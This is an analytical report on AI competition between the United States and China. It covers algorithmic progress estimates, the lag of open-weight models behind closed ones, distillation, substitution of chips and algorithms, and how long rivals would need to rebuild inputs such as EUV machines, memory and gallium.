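DeepSeek was already close to the frontier when its R1 model made its app famous in January 2025, and it had few users before then. Moonshot and Zhipu also came close with far fewer users than ChatGPT. Distillation may explain part of this. If so, it also weakens the hold that usage data gives, because a model trained on ChatGPT's answers picks up some of what ChatGPT learned from its users. Anthropic topped the Arena ranking with a much smaller consumer audience than OpenAI or Google, but it is weaker evidence that a lab can do without usage data, since its coding agent supplies the kind of records that may matter most.

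Developers can also start the feedback loop without users. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computer programs by clicking and typing. Its developers began with machine-generated examples and human labelling, then fed the agent's own attempts back into training. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a similar loop raised scores on two tests of computer use by more than 25 points. The gains were fairly small when the model labelled its own data and larger when a stronger model did the labelling. A developer that already has the strongest model therefore gains less from this method.

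Machine-generated text has limits too. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, but models trained repeatedly on such text tend to become repetitive and handle unusual cases worse. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Generated data works best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers and the main cost is computing. It is less proven in work such as legal advice, where checking an answer takes an expert.

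Businesses hold many of the best examples of that work, and their contracts often forbid AI companies from training on them. Foody argues that companies should "own" their intelligence by training a capable open model on their own tasks, a service that Mercor sells and he profits from. Still, an insurer with decades of claims files can use them to improve an open-weight Chinese model without showing them to OpenAI.

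## How long can algorithmic know-how be kept exclusive?

Frontier AI developers can usually keep the benefit of a new method to themselves for a few months, and occasionally for more than a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and open-weight developers needed more than a year to match it, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight rival.

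### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed for a given ability, and researchers usually state it as a yearly rate. If the rate is threefold, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations achieves as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁶ would have achieved a year earlier. Researchers call the larger number "effective compute". Better training data also reduces the compute a model needs, so most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from data.

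In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, and their range of 5 to 14 months implies yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The study covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it misses later gains from reinforcement learning.

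Estimates for later years are harder to make because once most models score close to 100% on a test, it can't tell them apart, and developers stop using it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that puts the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every test on one scale, so they could compare models that had taken different tests. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the study's main method gives a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across different families of models. Another way of fitting the data gives 20-fold.

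The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly later developers can match an earlier model with less compute. For each level of ability on a widely used index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any model before them, and takes the slope as the rate of progress. The median across all the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

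*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates yearly progress at individual capability levels, with results from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. One commenter argued that a reliable method would not give such scattered results. When the author left out two models that the commenter thought were distorting the average, it fell to 44-fold and the median barely moved. The commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

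All these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the rate of progress inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns. As a simple measure, it reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. An Epoch AI writer guesses that progress is around 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

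### Why followers need less compute

A company at the frontier has to discover what works, and it uses most of its research compute on experiments, many of which fail. A follower already knows the result is possible and often has some idea of how the leader got it, so it can skip many of the failed experiments. It can also train its model on answers from the leader's model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for o1.

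A leader can't use these shortcuts, so MIRI's 16-fold to 60-fold range is a much better guide to how fast abilities spread than to how fast the frontier moves. Followers also need a lot of compute for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more on them than on their final training runs. Even a developer that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working during that time.

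### How long leads last

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts a closed model as clearly better only if it is ahead in more than 95% of statistical re-runs, which shortens the measured lag. If the open model must have the higher estimated score to count as having caught up, the lag is six months.

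*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 separate tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber skills at six to seven months for Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

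The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning models, because the original R1 scored below o1 overall and only its May 2025 update closed the gap. For agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each new type of model, but that trend is based on only three points, and the last depends on which closed model is used for comparison.

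Each of these lags reflects more than secrecy. A follower may know the leader's method but lack the chips to use it. It may also match the leader's model by training on that model's answers, without learning how the leader built it.

### Is the true gap larger?

Public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can train on public questions or similar tasks, and open-weight developers seem to do this more than closed developers. The analysis also finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the gap has shrunk, but they also distrust the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher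 than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they prefer Fable for their own work.

The private tests could overstate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and the providers' software sometimes makes the models perform worse. OpenAI also had access to part of one private test, a set of hard mathematics problems.

Published lags are counted from a model's release, but companies have their best models earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic took about 114 days between finishing its Mythos model and releasing Fable. With a delay that long, a rival that matches a model four months after its release may be almost eight months behind what the leader had internally. Open-weight developers also hold models back, so the extra gap is the difference between the two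 delays, and nobody outside the companies knows how large that is.

### How methods get out

Most leading Chinese developers publish their methods, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its structure. American companies publish much less, but their researchers spread methods by gossiping and changing jobs. A product release can also reveal the most useful fact, that a method works, and rivals then assign more people and chips to it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having limited information about it. American laboratories also copy methods from Chinese papers.

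A thief can take either a method or a finished model. The weights of a frontier model take up so much space that security staff can watch for the transfer, but the idea behind a method may fit in a short message. A stolen method is less immediately useful than a stolen model, since the thief still has to train a model with it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal forum the year before where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology.

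Distillation copies a model's abilities without the methods behind them, and it needs little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, those would cost $100,000 and $2.5 million, while the computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million.

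A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while models trained on its answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion weights and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model good at long tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

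Several American companies have accused others of distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Google complained that one user had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. Companies can see these requests in their own records, so they are well placed to know that someone collected the answers. But they can't see how much the answers improved the rival's model, and they have a commercial interest in saying it was a lot.

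In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and tests of K3 provide some independent evidence. K3 does well on general tests, but when British and American government institutes tested how well it could exploit flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32.2%, above GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below the 76.2% average for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a rival could not have collected those answers. That fits the accusation, but Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking.

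### What is harder to copy

A downloaded model does not come with its training data or the unwritten skill of the people who ran the training. Epoch AI thinks that most of the recent gains in efficiency come from better data, including data that is carefully filtered, drawn from the right mixture of sources or written by other models. A rival can see that a developer's model is good at law or programming without knowing which examples made it so.

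A company can keep a whole model to itself, or sell it only to selected customers. Rivals then can't distil it and may not even know what is possible. The company loses revenue, but it can still use the model for its own research. Delaying a release over safety concerns has the same effect on rivals.

### Could secrecy make algorithms the chokepoint?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a few secret methods could be worth as much as a far larger cluster of chips depends on how long the secrets last. If methods improve *r*-fold a year and a company keeps its own to itself for *m* months, its advantage in effective compute is

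*r*^(*m*/12)

| Length of lead | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 100 times |

The United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. If American developers kept their methods exclusive for two years, they would have 144 to 1,600 times as much effective compute. With a four-month lead, they have only about 23 to 34 times as much. Supporters of tighter security can therefore argue that guarding secrets well would be worth more than most additional chips.

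Extending a lead that far would be difficult. A company would have to keep out hackers and give up sales of its best models to prevent distillation. It would also have to let fewer of its own researchers know how its models work, which would slow their research. Every American laboratory with similar knowledge would have to take the same precautions.

Rivals can also find the same idea independently. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to compute an answer. When several groups are working towards the same result, secrecy can hide the details of one group's method, but the others may be only months from reaching that result.

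A rarer and less obvious idea might stay exclusive for longer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to see where the gains in efficiency came from. They attribute 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, and most of the rest to training on more data for a model of a given size. Google published both ideas, so we don't know how long a company could have kept them secret. A company that found something as important today would be much less likely to publish it.

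That company would still need a lot of compute to get the full benefit. In these experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers estimate that all the improvements they tested would together give a gain of more than 20,000-fold at the scale of real models, but they had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude to get that figure. If large runs do benefit more, a rival with few chips would gain less from stealing such a method than the company that invented it gains from using it.

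## Can more of one input make up for less of another?

A developer that can't get enough of one input can try to use more of another. Huawei, for example, links large numbers of weaker chips, and DeepSeek designed its models to need fewer calculations. When a government withholds an input, a good substitute lets the rival continue at a higher cost, while a poor one limits what the rival can achieve, however much it spends.

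### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, if input A becomes 1% cheaper relative to input B, producers use about 2% more A for each unit of B. A standard formula for output Y is

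Y = (aAʳ + (1 − a)Bʳ)^(1/r)

Here *a* is the weight on A, between 0 and 1, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r).

Let *a* be 0.5 and start with one unit of each input, so that output is 1. Now raise A tenfold and keep B at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, and

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.8

Adding more A shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but leaves the second at 0.5, so output can never pass 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, and

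Y = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √1)² = 4.3

Output then keeps growing for as long as the producer adds A.

The same formula shows what happens when someone withholds B. Suppose the producer loses 90% of its supply and wants to get back to an output of 1:

| Elasticity | Output with ten times as much A | Ceiling when B stays at 1 | A needed to restore output after losing 90% of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | No amount is enough |
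| 1 | 3.2 | None | 10 units |
| 2 | 4.3 | None | 2.8 units |

At an elasticity of 0.5, withholding B leaves the producer unable to restore its output by buying more A. At 2, the producer can restore its output by buying nearly three times as much A, or four times as much if B is cut off completely. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the output the producer can reach by adding A alone, but the ceiling can be too high to matter. At 0.9, it is 512 times the starting output.

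Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for frontier AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure the elasticity between researchers and computing was inconclusive. The best available evidence comes from actual cases of substituting one input for another.

### More power and more chips for worse chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C accelerators so that they work almost like one machine. Its nearest Nvidia rival in 2025, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that each Ascend is about a third as fast as Nvidia's chip, but Huawei uses five times as many. Its system is therefore faster overall, at 300,000 trillion calculations a second compared with 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*).

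The Huawei system also draws 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much per calculation. Electricity is only about 6% of a large AI site's yearly cost, so using 2.5 times as much for the same computing would raise the total by about 9% if nothing else changed. China has plenty of power, so Patel and colleagues don't consider the extra demand a limiting factor there.

Linking so many chips is harder, because chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly, and extra chips help only if the connections are fast enough. Huawei's system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, and four of its 16 racks hold only switches. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power.

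Huawei still relied on foreign suppliers for the cluster's processors and memory. Patel and colleagues found that TSMC had made the vast majority of the processors, and that Huawei had got around the sanctions by buying wafers through another company. Most of the high-bandwidth memory came from Samsung. Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of it, enough for 1.6 million of these accelerators. At the cluster's speed per chip, those accelerators would equal about 1.3 million H100s, or 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

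Making up for weaker chips by using more of them also takes more memory. The CloudMatrix has 3.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's system but is only 1.7 times as fast, so it uses about twice as much memory per unit of computing. Memory is the main limit on Chinese chip output. Extra electricity can make up for inefficient chips only if there are enough of them.

Extra memory helps with some work. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the cluster ran DeepSeek's R1 model with more output per unit of chip speed than Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips achieved. This measure favours Huawei, because memory often limits how fast a chip can write an answer, and dividing output by calculating speed makes a slow chip with a lot of memory look good. Still, the result suggests that Huawei's hardware is a better substitute for Nvidia's in running models than its raw speed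 implies.

Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A year earlier it had deployed just over 300, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's chairmen. If all 1,000 systems have the full 384 chips, together they equal about 300,000 H100s.

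Making up for slower chips with more of them may get harder with each generation. Xu said the next system, the Atlas 950, would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's planned rival and 6.7 times the computing power, so each Huawei chip would be about an eighth as fast. The full version would have 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. But the version Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, and the company admits it can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

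According to the same article, the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as Nvidia's newest chip, but about a ninth of the speed in low-precision training. The makers' peak figures are only a rough guide, since Nvidia and Huawei use different number formats. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, each stack of memory that China obtains will support far less computing than it would in an Nvidia chip.

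### Better algorithms for fewer chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Its engineers reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, which they priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. Many people took this as the cost of building a frontier model.

The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's paper states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and data, and it assumes rented chips, which would cost far more to buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and similar estimates for some Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was the same, the computing behind V3 cost around $56 million.

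Even so, V3 was efficient. Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the model into small groups of weights and uses only a few groups for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time. At six calculations per token for each weight in use, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

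Using all 671 billion weights for every token would have taken 18 times as many calculations. The actual saving is smaller, because a conventional model could perform as well with fewer weights.

The design reduces the calculations needed but not the memory, because the chips still have to hold every weight. It suits Huawei's clusters, which have a lot of memory relative to their speed, but does little to ease China's memory shortage.

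### What new methods cost to develop

A country short of chips could only rely on better algorithms for long if it could develop them without many chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first systematic attempt to find out how much computing that takes. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one he went back to the original paper and estimated two things: the total calculations in its experiments, and the combined speed of the chips. These examples give the speed in H100s:

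| Method | Purpose | Year | Calculations | Chip speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 H100s |
| Transformer | Basic design of most current models | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 H100s |
| ZeRO | Spreads training across the memory of many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 H100s |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention on a single chip | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 H100s |
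| Multi-head latent attention | Shrinks what a model stores about earlier text | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | Not reported |

One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could repeat all the published transformer experiments in about a day and a half. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model. But several of these nine needed many chips at once, because they coordinate large clusters.

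Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods if nobody could have used more than eight H100s. A limit on total calculations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, gives a similar result. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

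The result for eight H100s is weaker than it looks. Only 23 of the 36 papers gave enough information to estimate chip speed, and none of those 23 is from 2024. Seven of the eight methods from that year used at least 6.6 × 10²² calculations, which would take eight H100s about 11 months. Multi-head latent attention would take them two years.

The number of calculations needed per method also rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding methods that needed almost none. Chip speed rose about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the typical method in 2028 will need 10²⁴ calculations and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level could slow progress, though China already has far more chips than that.

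Barnett acknowledges several gaps in the study. It counts published experiments but not failed ones. If a laboratory tries ten ideas for each one that works, it needs perhaps ten times the computing. The study also omits later training stages such as reinforcement learning, most of the follow-up work that shows whether a method still works in a big model, and closed laboratories such as OpenAI, which may run much larger experiments. But it also doesn't account for how researchers with few chips would adapt. They would run smaller tests, stop bad ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas, so a cap might do less damage than the figures suggest.

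Good algorithms saved DeepSeek a lot of computing, but finding them also took a lot. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for V3, and the published experiments behind those five used about 5 × 10²³ calculations in total, roughly a sixth of the number in V3's final training run.

### Machine-generated data for human data

DeepSeek also tested how far a model can improve without sample solutions written by people. In early 2025 it described R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. The model attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and software checked its answers. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

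R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on a small set of readable examples, and it scored 79.8%. So machine-made data seems to substitute well for human data where a computer can check the answer, and probably much less well elsewhere. Even R1-Zero started from a base model trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text.

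Replacing people in this way also takes more computing, so a developer can use chips to make up for a shortage of experts, but the method helps less if the developer is short of chips.

### Reaching a level and staying at the front

Substituting one input for another works much better for reaching a fixed level of ability than for keeping up with the leader. Suppose training a model today takes 10²⁶ calculations, which cost about $190 million at $2 per H100-hour. If methods improve threefold a year, reaching the same ability in three years will take 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and cost about $7 million. A government that withholds chips can delay a rival's access to that ability, but it probably can't prevent it for long.

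The leader benefits from better methods too. If one country has 16 times as much training compute as another and both adopt a method that triples what each chip can do, the first still has 16 times as much effective compute. The follower's time to reach the leader's current level, if its own stock of chips doesn't grow, is

ln(16) ÷ ln(*r*) years

where *r* is the yearly improvement in methods. At threefold a year this is about two and a half years. At 16-fold, one estimate of how fast followers improve, it is one year. By then the leader has moved on. Chinese models actually trail by much less than that, which is a sign that Chinese developers are substituting well.

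As with the transformer, a new method may also help developers more if they have more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training methods improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. At those rates, methods would improve 3.4-fold over three years for the small developer and almost 16-fold for the large one. The difference between China and the United States would be much smaller, because the leading Chinese developers also train large models.

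Running a trained model also takes chips. Better methods reduce the computation needed for each answer, but the country with 16 times as many chips can still produce about 16 times as many answers.

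## How long would it take a rival to rebuild each input?

If a country loses an input and has no good substitute, it has to make its own. Until it can, it lives off its stocks, so the holder's leverage lasts for roughly

W = R − S

R is the time a rival needs to rebuild the input, counted from the cut-off, and S is how long its stocks last, which is the amount in store divided by yearly use. If S is longer than R, the rival can rebuild before its stocks run out, so threatening a cut-off gives no leverage. Rationing lengthens S, because halving consumption makes the same stock last twice as long.

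### Gallium

China began licensing gallium exports in August 2023, when almost nobody else produced the metal. The Greek company METLEN is finishing a new plant and expects to make its first deliveries by mid-2027, according to AskTraders' *METLEN Plans 50 Tonnes of Gallium in 2028, Chairman Tells CNN*. That is about 46 months after the licences began. At the end of 2025 American users held about two months' supply. If China had cut them off completely in August 2023, and they had held the same stocks, the window would have been

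46 − 2 = 44 months

The window is much shorter now. Suppose China restores its ban on sales to the United States on 27 January 2027, when the current pause ends, and also closes the routes through third countries. American stocks would run out around the start of April, three months before METLEN's first deliveries. The plant needs about six months to reach its full rate of 50 tonnes a year. If output rises steadily, it would match American consumption of 19 tonnes a year by early September.

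That assumes METLEN sells everything to Americans. Its first customer is an American technology company, but Kitco reports that potential customers want several times what it plans to make. The shortage from a ban on every buyer outside China would also last far longer. S&P Global expects non-Chinese capacity to be 678 tonnes short of demand at the end of 2026, a gap that the announced projects would not close by 2030.

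Much of the 46 months was spent waiting for backers to commit. Alcoa's plant at Wagerup in Western Australia will extract gallium from an existing alumina refinery, so it needs no new mine or site infrastructure, according to Australian Mining's *MCA hails Wagerup gallium FID as 'significant step forward'*. Yet its backers did not commit until July 2026, almost three years after the controls began. Buyers could still get Chinese gallium in the meantime, and investors feared that China would cut its prices.

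Stockpiling gallium would have cost about as much as building new production. At the March 2026 price, 46 months of American consumption would cost around $150 million. The Pentagon is investing an estimated $174 million in Wagerup, which should produce 100 tonnes a year, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*.

### EUV lithography

ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, so China has no stock to draw on. Building its own will take longer than replacing any other input. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology appeared in 2019.

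In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team made it many times larger than ASML's to get more power. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aims to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

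A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports a claimed output of just over 15 watts. Commercial machines produce more than 600 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. At 15 watts, a machine would take roughly 40 times as long to expose each wafer. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure its light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected and focused it.

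Cymer, the American company that developed ASML's light source, needed about six years to go from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. That is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. At the same rate, getting from 15 watts to 600 would take

ln(600/15) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 9 years

At Cymer's pace, Langdao would take about seven years to reach 250 watts, the power ASML used for its first volume production. Langdao's staff estimate three to five years to volume production, according to iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии*. To reach 250 watts in that time, they would have to raise the power 1.8- to 2.6-fold every year. They could beat Cymer's pace because they know that the method works and roughly how. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese machine is "just a question of timeline".

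The mirrors are probably the hardest part of an EUV lithography machine to copy. Each has up to 100 thin layers of silicon and molybdenum and takes Zeiss months to make. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because it lacks such optics. Chinese engineers also need stages that align each layer of the chip precisely, and all the parts have to work together for months without breaking down. ASML buys from more than 800 suppliers, while the Shenzhen team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand. That works for one prototype but not for dozens of machines a year.

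Forecasts of 2030 and the late 2030s differ partly because they are about different events. The 2030 date is for the first working chips from a prototype. The Vietnamese news site Soha reports that François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, doubts that China can make EUV machines within the next decade. He puts China where ASML was in 2004, though he relies on patent filings, which are weak evidence that a machine works. Soha adds that a chipmaker needs at least two years to adopt an unfamiliar machine, one to compare it with its ASML machines and another to approve it for each layer of a chip. So even if the prototype makes chips in 2030, factories are unlikely to depend on Chinese EUV machines before 2032.

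### The older machines

Chinese factories lack EUV machines, so they use immersion lithography, an older method that prints finer detail by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. For the finest patterns, they expose the same layer several times, which adds steps and errors.

Most of China's immersion lithography machines come from ASML, so Western governments could still hurt Chinese chipmakers by stopping sales, spare parts and repairs. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has started making a domestic version and plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, 2026). ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). By late July Aishengna had delivered its first five, and factories were testing them (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography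 enters fab validation*, 2026). No chipmaker has confirmed using them in production. UBS expects China to make immersion machines in volume in two to five years.

### Factories and memory

TSMC broke ground on its first 5-nanometre factory in Taiwan in January 2018 and began volume production there in the first half of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first Arizona factory took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the end of 2024. American permits, a shortage of experienced construction workers and a thinner network of local suppliers slowed it down. In both cases TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed. A company that lacks either advantage can put up the building just as fast but will produce few chips it can sell.

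China's attempt to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better guide to how long it takes to acquire the know-how. CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary memory chips, began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and planned to start limited production around the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

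CXMT could partly make up for this with volume. It runs three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that its expansion plans could take the total past 600,000. Much of the money for this expansion comes from the global memory shortage. CXMT earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Its HBM could appear in commercial Chinese accelerators in 2027, about three years after the company began work on it.

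### Refineries and people

Rare-earth refineries outside China have taken longer than gallium plants. MP Materials restarted mining at Mountain Pass in California in 2018 and shipped its ore concentrate to China for processing. It began separating neodymium and praseodymium itself in 2023, but kept selling most of its concentrate to China until April 2025, when Beijing imposed retaliatory tariffs. Dysprosium, terbium and yttrium are harder to separate than these two light metals because they require more steps, and few engineers outside China have experience with them.

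A researcher with a four-year degree and a five-year PhD takes about nine years to train. China's count of AI researchers grew about fivefold in the nine years to 2024, which fits that timeline. A company can move faster if its country already has the graduates. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released V3 in late 2024, though its parent company already had researchers and chips.

The Shenzhen project also hired ASML veterans instead of waiting to train its own experts. Reuters' sources believe that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China has offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000. Bonuses of $700,000 for 100 engineers would come to $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine. About 100 recent graduates also work on the project, disassembling and reassembling parts. A camera above each desk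 records how they do it, and the recordings will still be available after the veterans retire for good.

### The inputs compared

These ranges run from the start of a serious effort. Some rest on one or two cases, so they are rough.

| Input | Rebuild time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 13 to 18 years or more | ASML took 18 years from prototype to commercial chips; China's effort dates from about 2019 and is unlikely to supply factories before 2032 |
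| Immersion machines | More than 20 years so far | Shanghai's SMEE has made lithography machines since 2002; UBS expects two to five more years |
| Leading-edge factory | 2 to 4 years | TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona, with the process and machines already available |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 years, one generation behind | CXMT, from 2024 to expected commercial use in 2027 |
| Gallium refining | 4 years for a first plant, over 7 for most of demand | METLEN's plant and forecasts for 2030 |
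| Rare-earth separation | 5 years or more | MP Materials, light metals only |
| Power for a large site | 2 to 8 years | Grid studies and new transmission lines, though private plants can be quicker |
| Researchers | Under 2 years to assemble a team, about 10 to train a generation | DeepSeek; growth in China's researcher numbers |
| Training data | Months | Developers replaced Scale AI in 2025 without visible delay |
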